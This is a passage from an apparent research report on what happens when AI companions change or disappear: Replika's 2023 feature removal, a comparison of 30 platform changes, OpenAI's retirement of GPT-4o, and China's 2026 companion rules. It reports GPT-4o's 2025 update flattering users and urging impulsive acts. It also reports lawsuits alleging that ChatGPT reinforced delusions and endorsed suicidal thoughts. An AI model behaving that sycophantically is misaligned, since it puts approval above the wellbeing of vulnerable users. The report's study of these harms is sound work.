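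The ban may have reduced income from subscriptions and advertising. It also saved the cost of generating replies for perhaps 2 million people, many of whom may have paid nothing. The figures don't show which effect was larger.

On 2 December 2026, Character.AI named the winning bidders in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). Smirks and Pangs Acquisition bid more than $32 million for the platform and plans to keep it running. Disney bid $20 million, mainly for a license to some of Character.AI's intellectual property. The court will hold a hearing on 7 and 8 December, and Character.AI expects to complete both deals around the end of the month.

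Adults' accounts, characters and chat histories will pass to the new owner, but those of users under 18 will not. This protects minors' private conversations from a buyer they didn't choose. However, teenagers may lose the old chats they kept after the ban unless they download them first.

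## Replika's removal of erotic role-play, and thirty companion changes compared

In February 2023, Replika's owner, Luka, removed erotic role-play, a paid feature that let people have sexual conversations with their companions. Users had no warning, whereas Character.AI gave its teenage users four weeks' notice that their chats would end. Replika's users could still log in and talk to a companion with the same name, but many wrote as if someone had died.

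### What Replika removed and later restored

On 2 February 2023, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered Luka to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy, and it published the order the next day. The Garante feared that Replika could harm children and emotionally vulnerable people, and objected that Luka did not check users' ages. Erotic role-play disappeared at about the same time, including for users outside Italy. *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2024) treats 3 February as the date of the removal.

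Only subscribers had been able to use the feature, but users of the free version also complained that their companions' personalities had changed. *"Death" of a Chatbot* (Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and Pataranutaporn, 2026) reports that users called their companions "cold", "hollow" and "lobotomized". A filter for sexual content could affect someone like Desmond, who only wants company. If he said he missed being hugged and the filter caught the remark, his companion might briskly change the subject instead of offering sympathy as it used to.

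On 24 March, seven weeks after removing erotic role-play, Replika restored it only for users who had joined before 1 February. Its chief executive, Eugenia Kuyda, said that the only way to make up for their loss was to "give them their partners back exactly the way they were". The cut-off makes sense as a way to repair harm, because newer users had lost nothing. It also meant that a feature Luka had withdrawn under regulatory pressure returned to the people most likely to be attached to it.

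### When the companion seems to be someone else

De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues attribute the reaction to identity discontinuity, a user's sense that the companion is not the same individual after a change. People make similar judgments about each other. If a gentle man becomes cruel after a brain injury, his wife may say that he is no longer the man she married, even though he has the same face and remembers the wedding. The judgment depends on which traits change. In one of the researchers' experiments, people thought that a companion's identity changed more if it turned cold or stopped erotic role-play than if it lost its facial expressions.

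To study the removal, the researchers collected 12,793 posts by 3,784 people on Replika's Reddit forums in January and February 2023. The forums went from about 24 positive and 23 negative posts a day before the removal to 60 positive and 141 negative afterwards, and negative posts remained unusually common for nearly a month. The daily share of negative posts rose by an average of 11 percentage points. That share fell slightly over the same weeks of 2022 and after a different Replika update in June 2023, so neither the season nor updates in general explain the rise.

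Posts containing phrases such as "I want to die" or "I feel alone" increased from 4 to 63, or from 0.13% to 0.65% of all posts. Posts mentioning refunds increased from 3 to 321, so some of the anger came from customers who had lost something they had paid for. But the researchers also read 100 posts that their software had labelled as sad. Sixty-five of these expressed sadness explicitly, and 40 connected it to the complete loss of the companion.

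In one survey, 120 Replika users imagined losing their companion, a pet and several favorite products, and rated their disappointment and mourning separately on 100-point scales. Average disappointment was about 75 for both the companion and a favorite app. Average mourning was higher for the companion (64) than for any of the products, and only the pet scored higher (75). These users came from Replika's own online communities, and about half saw their companion as a partner, so casual users would probably mourn less.

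De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues then tested the explanation by asking 320 users of various companion apps to imagine an update. Some read that their companion had turned cold and no longer wanted deep conversations, while others read that nothing had changed. Some in each group also read that they could return to the old version.

| Imagined update | Average mourning, no way back | Average mourning, with a way back |
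|---|---|---|
| The companion turns cold | 51 | 39 |
| Nothing changes | 8 | 16 |

When people were offered a way to return to the earlier version of their companion after a harmful change, they mourned less, but they still mourned. When nothing had changed, the offer made people slightly more uneasy, perhaps because it made them suspect a hidden change.

Users can also mourn a companion after it improves. In another experiment, with 302 users, mourning averaged 14 when nothing changed and 21 when the companion became better at understanding language. It averaged 40 when the companion could also talk to more than 8,000 other people at once and be in love with over 600 of them. Participants agreed that this last companion was technically more capable, but many no longer felt that it was theirs.

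People can misjudge how they would feel about an event they only imagine, but there is also some evidence from the actual removal. *Can Generative AI Chatbots Emulate Human Connection?* describes a survey of Replika users soon afterward, in which those who felt that their companion's identity had changed reported more mourning and worse well-being. The causation could run either way, since a grieving user may be more likely to say that the companion is gone. The experiments assigned the changes at random, which makes the researchers' explanation, that the perceived change in identity caused the distress, more plausible.

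De Freitas reports that Replika's change led to stronger signs of loss on Reddit than OpenAI's switch to GPT-5 did. People who described either chatbot as an attachment partner were more likely than others to show poor mental health and to long for the old version.

### Thirty changes on nineteen platforms

Replika is a single, unusual case, since few companies remove a sexual feature without notice. *Disrupted Companionship* (Do, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) compares 30 changes that affected existing relationships with chatbots on 19 platforms between February 2023 and May 2026. Sixteen of the platforms were dedicated companions, including three mental health chatbots and one robot, and the other three were general chatbots. The researchers sorted the changes into six types and judged whether each removed or severely restricted something that users relied on to maintain the relationship.

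| What changed | Number of changes | Example | How many cut into the relationship |
|---|---|---|---|
| An app, character or model disappeared | 11 | The companion app Soulmate closed | 11 |
| Users could chat less or keep less of their chats | 7 | Chai showed only the last 14 days of chat history | 4 |
| The company narrowed what conversations could cover | 5 | Character.AI restricted romantic chats for teenagers | 5 |
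| A new model ran the same companion | 4 | Users found Character.AI's characters more repetitive | 1 |
| Users lost one way to reach the companion | 2 | SpicyChat left Apple's App Store but stayed on the web | 0 |
| A feature disappeared | 1 | Replika removed erotic role-play | 1 |

The technical size of a change does not reliably predict its effect on a relationship. All five restrictions on conversation left the app running but removed something users did with their companions. Losing access to SpicyChat's iPhone app is less convenient for users, but the companion is the same on the website.

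Of the 30 changes, 15 had a safety or regulatory reason, 11 had a commercial reason and 5 were part of technical development, with one change counted in two groups. The safety and regulatory group includes changes that app stores required and Character.AI's removal of characters after copyright claims. Far fewer than half of the changes were therefore attempts to protect users from dependence.

Do and colleagues call a change that cuts into the relationship a "relational discontinuity" and treat it as one of four risk factors. The other three are that the change directly affects especially vulnerable people, that the company did not explain it properly beforehand, and that the company offered no practical help. Practical help could be a refund, a copy of the conversations, temporary access to the old version or mental health support. An apology did not count. A company can judge all four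 factors before making a change, so it can use them to plan.

Twenty-two of the 30 changes came without practical help and 20 without adequate notice. Soulmate's owner announced the app's closure about a week ahead but offered no help. Embodied, which made the Moxie robot for children aged five to ten, had to shut down when a funding round collapsed, but it warned families and released OpenMoxie, software meant to keep the robot's basic functions working. Nine of the changes directly affected vulnerable groups such as children.

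### Measuring a community before and after a change

Do and colleagues measured reactions to the 19 changes that had a clear date and enough discussion on Reddit. They analyzed about 7.1 million posts and comments from 44 communities devoted to the platforms, using an interrupted time series. They used posts from the 90 days before a change to forecast what a community's posts would have been like without it, then compared that forecast with the actual posts from the 14 days after.

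Suppose the share of anxious posts in a community rose from 4.0% to 4.9% over the 90 days before the change. The forecast would continue that trend to about 5%. If the actual share after the change was 6%, only the extra percentage point would count as a possible effect. Comparing the averages before and after would wrongly include the earlier rise.

Other events on the same day, such as alarming news, might also make posts more anxious. The researchers therefore also followed three Reddit communities, on films, mental health and Amazon's Alexa voice assistant, that the changes did not directly affect. If anxious posts rose there too, the model would attribute part of the rise to outside events.

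Software used the words and short phrases in each post to label it for signs of anxiety, stress, depression, loneliness and suicidal thoughts. It separately scored how emotionally charged the language of grief was. The researchers then combined all 19 changes in one model to estimate the average effect and how much each risk factor altered it.

### What made the reactions worse

On average, anxiety, stress and suicidal language increased immediately after a change. The emotional charge of grief-related language also rose, by about a quarter of its usual spread before the changes. The table gives the main estimates with their 95% intervals, the ranges in which the true values probably lie according to the model.

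| Comparison | Kind of language | Change in odds | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| After an average change, compared with the forecast | Anxiety | +10.1% | +0.3% to +20.6% |
| | Stress | +5.8% | +0.2% to +11.9% |
| | Suicidal thoughts | +11.5% | −1.2% to +25.3% |
| Changes that cut into the relationship, compared with those that did not | Suicidal thoughts | +45.6% | +10.2% to +90.9% |
| | Loneliness | +35.2% | +2.7% to +77.4% |
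| Changes without practical help, compared with those with some | Loneliness | +49.2% | +7.2% to +108.0% |

When something is rare, its odds and its frequency change by almost the same percentage. If 100 of every 10,000 posts in a community contained suicidal language, an 11.5% increase in the odds would raise the number to about 111.

The intervals are wide, so the direction of these effects is better established than their size. The interval for suicidal language after an average change includes a small decrease. Do and colleagues still reported that result because they selected results by their confidence in the direction of the effect, accepting that about one in twenty might have the direction wrong.

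Whether a change cut into the user's relationship with the companion made the most consistent difference. Changes that did so were associated with larger increases in suicidal language, loneliness, stress and depression, though the intervals for stress and depression include zero. Surprisingly, the language of grief also tended to be more positive after these changes. Similarly, posts that software labelled as joyful became more common after Replika's change, because users were joking bitterly, sharing fond memories and exchanging ways around the filter.

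A lack of practical help was initially associated with more loneliness, but the difference shrank by about 3.8% a day. At that rate it would disappear after ten or eleven days, within the two-week study period. The increase in stress after an average change would take about fifteen days to fade. The researchers found no comparable decline for suicidal language.

Poor communication made no detectable difference at first, but signs of depression then grew slightly faster after changes the company had not explained. The researchers also detected no difference for changes that affected vulnerable groups. This is only weak evidence that children cope as well as adults, because few of the changes targeted such groups and young children like Moxie's owners don't post on Reddit.

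### What forum posts leave uncertain

Reddit communities don't represent all users. Their members are probably more attached to their companions than most users are, and a change to a companion can also affect who posts. On the Replika forums, posts rose from 93 to 374 a day after the removal. If distressed users who had been silent started posting while contented ones stayed away, the posts would become sadder even if no individual's mood had changed much.

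A program that labels words cannot diagnose anyone, and it may be especially unreliable here because users often describe the end of a companion as a death. A program trained partly on posts from a forum for suicidal people might label "they killed her and I can't go on without her" as suicidal even if the user is grieving and has no wish to die. Such errors would be most common after changes that ended a relationship, so they could inflate the 45.6% difference. Some of the distress was certainly serious, however. When De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues read 100 Replika posts related to serious mental health problems, 34 explicitly described such problems and 32 blamed the change.

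Do and colleagues included a change only if users lost access completely or there was evidence that they had reacted badly. Their average is therefore weak evidence about routine updates that nobody minded. They also had only 19 changes to compare, so they could not fully separate the risk factors from other differences between the platforms.

Two weeks is also too short to show whether people recovered. Some may have found another companion and felt better, or gone back to friends and been glad of the change a year later. Others may have stopped posting because they felt worse.

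Distress at losing a companion doesn't prove that the user was dependent on it, since a user who wasn't dependent could grieve too. Alcívar Ponce, Zambrano Vélez and colleagues (2026), in *Emotional Dependency and Parasocial Grief*, reviewed 14 studies of altered or lost companions and concluded that the reactions resemble those to a breakup or bereavement. They add that the evidence does not establish emotional dependence on a companion as a clinical disorder.

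### Advance warning and the end of Soulmate

One small experiment suggests that advance warning can soften the loss of a companion. Kim, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *No Time to Say Goodbye*, had 26 people talk to an AI companion, then ended the interaction either suddenly or after a warning. The people who got a warning felt less loss, and the clearest difference was in sadness. The effect was about twice as large among people who had felt a strong bond with the companion as among the others.

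These estimates are very uncertain because each group had only about 13 people, and perhaps six or seven once the researchers divided them by the strength of their bond with the companion. The participants also had far less history with the companion than someone who has used Replika for years. Kim and colleagues found no commercial drawback to giving a warning, but such a small experiment could easily have missed one.

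Users of the Soulmate app had warning before it closed in 2023. Jaime Banks, a communication researcher at Syracuse University, collected written answers from 58 users in the days before and after the shutdown. Many used the time to prepare for the end with their companions, and most saved the companion's personality to recreate it on another platform. One user, whom Scientific American calls Mike, said "I hope she can come back" about his companion, Anne.

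Most of the 58 still experienced the closure as a literal or metaphorical death. According to Syracuse University, a few were only disappointed, while others were distraught and turned to other users on forums for support. Banks warns that people may grieve without support if those around them don't recognize the loss as real. Desmond, for example, might not dare to tell his card partners about his companion, although they would know what to say if his dog died.

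A week's notice therefore gave Soulmate's users time to prepare, but they still grieved. This is compatible with Kim and colleagues' result, since a loss can be smaller than it would have been and still be severe. It also fits the comparison by Do and colleagues, in which communication played a weak role. But they used a single date for each change, so they could not separate distress at the announcement from distress at the change itself. A warning might move some of the distress earlier without reducing the total.

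### Whether to leave a way back

De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues recommend letting users return to an earlier version, which reduced mourning in their experiment. But Poonsiriwong and colleagues found a danger in hoping that a change can be reversed. They used a language model to search 307,717 posts from five Reddit communities for accounts of companions that had changed or ended, and read about 800 of them closely. Users who thought a change was reversible often tried repeatedly to repair the companion, while those who considered the loss final tended to look back on the relationship and move on.

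One user repeatedly loaded archives of old conversations and letters into a chatbot, then watched the companion "glitch, and die again". The user called this an addiction and a "cyclical sequence of pain". Grief researchers call it "ambiguous loss" when someone is neither fully present nor fully gone, and consider it especially hard to get over.

The two findings concern different situations. In the experiment, the company guaranteed a return to the old companion, whereas the users on Reddit could only hope for one and try improvised repairs. Replika's users were in the second situation for seven weeks, since they did not know whether the feature would return. A company should say at once whether it intends to restore what it removed and, if so, give a date.

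Poonsiriwong and colleagues also conclude that people get more closure when they end the relationship themselves, but some people who chose to leave grieved intensely or kept trying to get the companion back. One married man deleted an app because he was spending more and more time in its fantasy world, and wrote afterwards that he felt empty and broken. People who choose to leave may also be readier for the relationship to end, which would make the ending easier for them whatever the company did.

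### Proposals for better endings

Knox and colleagues list harmful traits of AI companions, including the lack of a natural end and vulnerability to being discontinued by the company. Friendships between people often fade when someone moves away or changes jobs, but a companion app gives users no such occasion to stop. Poonsiriwong and colleagues propose a cloud-shaped companion, among other designs, with a limited lifespan that the user knows about from the start. As the end approaches, it helps the user apply what they practiced in their conversations to relationships with people.

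*What Happens When an AI Companion “Dies”?*, a summary of the researchers' work on an OpenAI forum, recommends more conventional measures for companies, such as announcing changes in advance, saying whether they are permanent, phasing a companion out gradually and giving users a readable copy of their chats. The researchers also want companies to direct users toward new activities and other people so that users don't keep trying to revive the old companion. They have designed example screens for these ideas but have not tested whether they reduce distress.

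Do and colleagues propose that before any change, companies ask whether it removes something that relationships depend on, and leave alone anything the change need not affect. Luka could have applied this to Replika. If it wanted to stop sexual conversations with children, it could have checked ages first and kept the feature for adults. If it wanted to end sexual conversations for everyone, it could have tested whether the new filter also made companions respond coldly when users only wanted comfort.

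Practical help is harder to design when a change is meant to end a harmful relationship. If an app closes because the company ran out of money, users can welcome a complete copy of their chats without defeating the purpose of the closure. But if a company withdraws a companion because users have become dependent on it, the same copy lets them rebuild it elsewhere, perhaps on an app with fewer safeguards. The company could give users the conversations as a keepsake and withhold the settings that shaped the companion's personality. That would slow some users down, but the person who kept reviving a companion from old letters needed little more than the text.

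## The withdrawal of GPT-4o

OpenAI removed its GPT-4o model from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026. Users kept their old conversations, but a newer model answered when they continued them. OpenAI had introduced GPT-4o in May 2024, and some people had come to regard it as a friend or partner. In the ten months before the removal, OpenAI revised GPT-4o, replaced it, brought it back and diverted some of its conversations to another model.

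### From the flattering update to the retirement

| Date | What OpenAI did | Reason it gave |
|---|---|---|
| 24–25 April 2025 | Released an update that made GPT-4o more flattering | To improve its default personality |
| 28 April 2025 | Began restoring the earlier version | The update was sycophantic and raised safety concerns, including emotional over-reliance |
| 7 August 2025 | Replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, without warning | GPT-5 was more advanced |
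| Within days | Brought GPT-4o back for paying users | They wanted more time and liked its warmth |
| Late September 2025 | Sent sensitive chats to another model, even if the user had chosen GPT-4o | Safety |
| 29 January 2026 | Announced that GPT-4o would leave ChatGPT in 15 days | Few people still used it, and newer models had improved |

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the April update went wrong partly because the company had started using people's thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an extra signal in training. The company believes that this and other changes, each of which had looked good alone, together weakened the signal that had limited flattery. The small group of users who tried the new version liked it. Some expert testers felt its behavior was slightly off, but OpenAI had no pre-launch test for sycophancy and trusted the users' reaction.

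For several days, an updated version of GPT‑4o flattered people, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. Users' approval is a poor guide to whether a chatbot is good for them, because they may approve of replies simply for telling them they are right.

Diverting sensitive chats to another model that September was closer to a measure against dependence than finally retiring GPT-4o was. Users who had selected GPT-4o noticed that another model answered when they raised emotional subjects, according to *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026), an article by the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI (量子位). Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, described this as a safety mechanism. Users responded by petitioning OpenAI to stop passing off another model as GPT-4o.

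Suppose a man tells GPT-4o that his father has died, and an unfamiliar model replies when he most wants the companion he knows. But a bad reply could also do the most damage at that moment, so OpenAI had a reason to choose the model it considered safer.

### How many people 0.1% could be

In the retirement notice, OpenAI (2026) wrote that GPT-5.2 now accounted for most use and that 0.1% of users chose GPT-4o each day. It added that newer models offered the personality and creative help GPT-4o's users had asked for, and that retiring old models let the company concentrate on the ones most people used.

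OpenAI did not say how many people this was. *OpenAI retires GPT-4o model from ChatGPT consumer app* puts the number at about 800,000, assuming 800 million total users. If OpenAI meant 0.1% of the people who open ChatGPT on a given day, and half of all users do so, the number would be 400,000. The number could also be higher, because different people may have chosen GPT-4o on different days. If each used it every other day, 800,000 daily users would mean 1.6 million people.

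The percentage also understates GPT-4o's popularity among people who could choose it. APH Networks' *OpenAI Kills GPT-4o, the Model That Praised Everyone to a Fault* points out that free users could not choose it. If one user in twenty paid for ChatGPT, 0.1% of all users would be 2% of those who paid. According to a February 2026 petition, ChatGPT had also been switching people to GPT-5 automatically for months, so they had to change back by hand. People who still used GPT-4o had gone to some trouble to do so, and many probably cared a good deal about losing it.

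OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15% of weekly users show possible signs of heightened attachment, which is a similar share. But the two groups may not overlap much, because users can also be attached to GPT-5 and some may prefer GPT-4o for practical reasons, such as the quality of its copywriting.

### What the #keep4o posts expressed

The protest against GPT-4o's first removal spread on X under the hashtag #keep4o. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) collected 1,482 English-language posts with that hashtag from 6 to 14 August 2025. The posts came from 381 accounts, and the ten most active accounts wrote 28% of them.

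Two researchers checked every post for ten themes. They found attachment to GPT-4o in 27% of posts, practical reliance on it in 13%, and both in 6.3%. One user said that a companion called Rui could not exist on another model: "Without the 4o, he's not Rui." Another, who ran a creative business, called the sudden loss a huge blow to the work.

The Decoder's *New research suggests AI model updates are now "significant social events"* also gives 27%, matching the total in the paper. This is a share of posts, not people, and it depends on which themes count as attachment. Under relationships, Lai includes a theme for posts that treat the model as more than a tool and expect it to understand feelings. That theme alone appears in 33% of posts, so the 27% must leave it out. Including it would raise the share to between 33% and 41%.

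The 13% figure is also ambiguous. Only 55 posts, or 3.7%, concerned productivity. Most of the others in this group were apparently about feeling valued and understood, which is not really a practical matter.

Lai then tested whether posts about losing the choice of model were more likely than other posts to contain two kinds of protest language, one about rights and the other about grief and betrayal. Software identified each kind of content by searching for phrases, such as "no option" or "forced" for lost choice. Rights language appeared in 27.7% of the posts that mentioned lost choice and 14.9% of the others. The difference in grief and betrayal language was small enough to be due to chance.

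Lai concludes that lost choice was a key catalyst of the collective protest, but acknowledges that the data show only associations. The association is not very surprising, since complaining of having no choice is already close to claiming a right to choose. The most striking figure, that 51.6% of posts with the most forceful language about lost choice also claimed rights, is based on only 31 posts. The software also missed about nine-tenths of the posts that human readers had judged to mention lost choice.

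Other studies suggest that attachment mattered well beyond this hashtag. *Emotional Attachment to ChatGPT Surged After GPT-4o, Reddit Study Finds* (2026) summarizes an analysis of 137,154 Reddit posts, in which at least 30.5% of complaints about GPT-5 showed emotional engagement. The researchers contrast this with OpenAI's estimate that such engagement makes up 1.9% of ChatGPT use. Both figures could be right, because a rare use can account for many complaints if those users have the most to lose. *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) compared 150 Japanese and English posts from 8 and 9 August and found more attachment in the Japanese ones, so Lai's English-language sample may not represent users elsewhere.

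### Lawsuits alleging harm and users who say GPT-4o helped

Adam Raine's family sued OpenAI on 26 August 2025 for wrongful death, strict products liability and negligence, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025). Seven more suits followed in November on behalf of six adults and a teenager, four of whom had died by suicide. Their central allegation is that OpenAI released GPT-4o early despite internal warnings that it was too sycophantic and psychologically manipulative, according to the Japanese website 誰が何をしたか覚えていよう, citing an Associated Press report. OpenAI called the cases heartbreaking and said it was reviewing the complaints.

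On 30 January 2026, the day after the retirement notice, a San Francisco judge ordered 13 suits to be coordinated so that one court could handle their shared legal questions, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026). National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) puts the number at 12 and describes allegations that ChatGPT reinforced delusions, endorsed suicidal thoughts and told people how to harm themselves.

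The later rulings reported in the news concern procedure and do not settle whether GPT-4o caused anyone's death. In April 2026 a federal judge let a related suit proceed alongside the state cases, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026). In August the San Francisco court approved the plaintiffs' lead lawyers, as MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026) reports.

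Eight American states filed their own suits on 14 October 2026. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, report that the states allege OpenAI worked to manipulate users and build dependency, citing some models' sycophancy and imitation of human emotion as evidence. In its account of the April 2025 update, OpenAI describes a training mistake rather than a plan, but admits that it launched the update despite its testers' doubts.

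Many users, by contrast, say that GPT-4o helped them. In one post from Lai's collection, the writer credits it with saving them from anxiety and depression. QbitAI, citing Forbes, reports that autistic and other neurodivergent users relied on it to sort out their feelings and put them into words. Sixth Tone describes a student who used it as a study assistant until one night, exhausted and full of self-doubt, she confided in it and its reply startled her. Two weeks after the retirement, more than thirty people held a vigil outside OpenAI's San Francisco headquarters, with hundreds of paper cranes and messages about how the model had helped them.

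No court or experiment has tested these accounts, and some of the users might have recovered without GPT-4o. But the accounts and the claims in the lawsuits could both be true. A model that readily takes the user's side could comfort a student who underrates herself and seriously harm a man who believes his neighbors are poisoning him.

A critic called Terre, cited in VentureBeat's *OpenAI is ending API access to fan-favorite GPT-4o model in February 2026*, regards the campaign to save GPT-4o as evidence of the problem because, in Terre's view, the model had become so good at pleasing people that they resisted its retirement. That may be true of some users, but people also protest when a company takes away a good tool, so the protest alone doesn't distinguish dependent users from satisfied ones.

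### Whether OpenAI meant to reduce dependence

In its notice *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, OpenAI mentions neither dependence nor the lawsuits, and even promises to address "overly cautious or preachy responses" in newer models. According to the notice, GPT-5, GPT-4.1 and two smaller models left ChatGPT on the same day as GPT-4o, and GPT-5.1 followed on 11 March. The company was evidently retiring old models in general.

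Some observers nevertheless believe the lawsuits were decisive. OECD's *OpenAI Faces Lawsuits After GPT-4o AI Companion Linked to Mental Health Harms* (2026), an AI-generated entry in a database of AI incidents, says that they prompted the retirement, and the writer in Sixth Tone says they forced OpenAI to act. OpenAI has not confirmed this, and the timing is ambiguous. The company kept GPT-4o in ChatGPT for more than five months after the Raine suit. It also left versions of the model in its API, through which other companies and programmers use OpenAI's models. If liability had been its only concern, it would probably have acted sooner and more thoroughly. Still, taking GPT-4o out of a consumer app reduced the risk of new claims.

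Cost may have contributed too, because an old model needs computing capacity and maintenance even if few people use it. OpenAI published no figures on the cost.

Whatever the motive, the retirement moved people to models that handle emotional reliance better in OpenAI's own tests. But it would have been a poorly targeted treatment for dependence. It affected users who weren't dependent, such as the copywriter who liked GPT-4o's slogans, and did nothing for people dependent on newer models. If Ruth had been using GPT-4o, she would have found another chatbot in the same window after her next quarrel.

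### Whether the personality controls answered the complaint

In April 2025, OpenAI promised users a choice of default personalities. By January 2026, users could choose a base style such as "Friendly" and adjust ChatGPT's warmth and enthusiasm. OpenAI cited these controls as one reason it could retire GPT-4o.

The controls address the complaint that GPT-5 was cold, but not the complaint about lost choice, because users can adjust the new model but can't return to the old one. They also can't restore Rui, whose user believed that he existed only in GPT-4o. A close imitation might satisfy some other users, since the experiments on Replika suggest that people judge a companion's identity largely by its personality.

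It is also unclear what users missed. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) tested the claim that later models had lost GPT-4o's empathy and rejected it. If that is right, people who called the newer models "robotic" and "soulless" may have missed GPT-4o's flattery or its familiar turns of phrase. Heidelberg University's *Your 5 is Not My 4o* describes users' separate complaint that GPT-5 sounded condescending and treated genuine emotions as symptoms. A warmth setting might soften this tone, but it wouldn't necessarily change when ChatGPT treats a user as needing help.

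The controls could also work against OpenAI's efforts to reduce dependence, because a user who is too attached can turn up the warmth. But a chatbot can be warm without flattering the user, and could still ask Ruth how her boyfriend saw the quarrel. OpenAI has not reported whether users who choose more warmth become more attached, or whether the controls satisfied people who had preferred GPT-4o.

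### What happened to GPT-4o's users

Nobody appears to have published a study of where GPT-4o's users went. Lai found relatively few posts about moving to another service, and attributes this to users seeing the companion as inseparable from OpenAI's model and therefore not worth trying to rebuild elsewhere, whereas many Soulmate users had tried to rebuild theirs. But the posts Lai studied come from nine days in August 2025, when users could still hope that OpenAI would reverse the withdrawal, as it soon did. People may have behaved differently after February 2026, when OpenAI did not relent. Some posted screenshots of cancelled subscriptions, but these don't show whether they moved to a companion app, another general chatbot or nothing at all.

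People with some technical skill could keep using GPT-4o through the API, but that option is disappearing. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, the version "chatgpt-4o-latest" left the API on 17 February 2026. OpenAI has scheduled the removal of the oldest version for 23 October and of the two remaining standard versions for 14 January 2027.

The campaign continues on a smaller scale. By 11 October 2026, a petition to keep GPT-4o in ChatGPT had 23,930 signatures, equal to about 3% of the estimated 800,000 daily users. Some campaigners now ask only for the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, so that they can run it themselves. In July 2026 a coalition led by an Austrian digital rights group argued that releasing the weights would be safe because OpenAI had rated GPT-4o a low risk for cybersecurity, biological threats and autonomy in its safety document. But OpenAI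 had also flagged the risk of emotional dependency in that document, according to the summary of the Reddit study. If the weights were public, anyone could run GPT-4o without OpenAI's later safeguards, and the company could no longer withdraw it.

As a fallback, the coalition asks OpenAI to promise not to delete GPT-4o's weights. Anthropic made such a promise in November 2025 for every model it has released publicly. QbitAI reports that Anthropic also kept Claude Opus 3 available to paying users after retiring it in January 2026. OpenAI could store GPT-4o's weights without letting anyone use them, which might comfort people who think of the retirement as a death. It might also keep some of them waiting for the model to return, like the user who kept trying to revive a companion from old letters.

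## China's 2026 rules on AI companions

China's government explicitly targeted emotional dependence, which OpenAI never gave as its reason for withdrawing GPT-4o. On 10 April 2026, the Cyberspace Administration of China and four other state agencies issued rules for chatbots that imitate a human personality and offer ongoing emotional interaction. Around 15 July, when the rules took effect, the owners of Doubao, Qwen and Yuanbao, three of the country's major chatbots, removed the companions users had created in them. The rules restrict such companions but do not ban them for adults.

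### What the rules require

According to a full translation by the Japanese law firm City-Yuwa, *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), the rules cover any service for the Chinese public that imitates a person's character, way of thinking and style of communication to provide ongoing emotional interaction, such as care, company or support. Tools for customer service, answering questions, work, education and research are exempt only if they involve no such interaction.

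A general chatbot could therefore lose the exemption when people use it for comfort. The rules do not define "ongoing", and Just Security's *China's First AI Companion Rules Draw a New Line* notes that companies have to decide much of this themselves. If Ruth lived in China, it would be unclear whether fifteen minutes of reassurance after each quarrel brought her chatbot under the rules.

The main duties during a conversation depend on what is happening to the user:

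| Situation | What the company must do |
|---|---|
| Any use | Make clear that the user is dealing with AI and not a person |
| Each time continuous use passes two hours | Remind the user to watch the time |
| Signs of excessive dependence or addiction | Show a pop-up or other prominent notice that the replies are AI-generated |
| Extreme emotions | Produce calming replies and encourage the user to seek help |
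| Clear danger to life, or a serious financial loss | Intervene, and contact the user's guardian or emergency contact |

The two-hour reminder applies to every user. Two English summaries, Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) and Sixth Tone's *China Bans AI Romantic Partners, Virtual Relatives for Minors* (2026), link it to signs of dependence, but Article 18 sets out the reminder separately from the duty concerning those signs. Like the American reminders, the Chinese one depends on continuous use and could miss Leila.

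When a company sees that a user is becoming dependent, the rules specifically require it to show a notice that the companion is not human. This is a mild response to a problem the government considers serious. Laestadius and Campos-Castillo also fear that such notices could hurt attached users who already know the companion is software.

The rules don't explain how to recognize dependence. *China Is Worried About AI Companions. Here's What It's Doing About Them* (Singer and Sheehan, 2026) reports that the December 2025 draft told companies to assess users' emotions and how dependent they were. The final text drops that instruction and requires a notice only once a company has discovered signs of dependence. Companies can therefore analyze fewer private conversations, but those that make little effort to detect dependence will warn few dependent users.

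Article 8 forbids companies to pander to users so much that they induce emotional dependence or addiction and damage users' real relationships. Article 10 forbids them to design services with the goal of replacing social interaction, controlling users psychologically or inducing dependence.

Both will be hard to enforce. A company can describe its companion as an addition to friends and family, whatever its effect on users. On a strict reading, Article 8 also requires damage to a real relationship. A regulator reading Ruth's chats might never learn that her friends had drifted away.

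Companies must also let users copy and delete their chat histories, and must stop the service promptly when a user asks to leave. A company that closes a service must tell users in advance or, if it can't, announce the closure promptly. The rules set no minimum notice period.

### Minors and enforcement

The rules for minors are stricter. Companies may not offer them virtual partners, relatives or other intimate relationships, and children under 14 need a parent's or guardian's consent for any other companion service. Noor, at 14, would not need her mother's permission to talk to a permitted character. It is unclear whether a close virtual friend would be permitted, since partners and relatives are only examples of what is banned.

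Companies must identify minors and switch them to a special mode or take other measures. This mode has to include optional time limits and regular reminders of real life. Parents must be able to receive safety alerts, see an overview of their child's use, block particular characters and restrict spending.

To enforce these rules, regulators rely heavily on checks before a product reaches the public. A company must assess the safety of a companion service before launching it or adding related features, and again when the service reaches a million registered users or 100,000 monthly users. The company sends the results to the provincial regulator, and app stores must check that it has. The assessment covers users' ages and how long they use the service but, as Just Security points out, has no separate category for emotional dependence.

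China's fines are small. A company that refuses to correct a violation can be fined up to 100,000 yuan, or up to 200,000 (about $30,000) if someone's life or health was harmed. New York can fine a company about $15,000 for each day of a violation. But Chinese regulators can also stop a service from registering new users or order it to close, which a large company has much more reason to fear.

### What the companies chose to do

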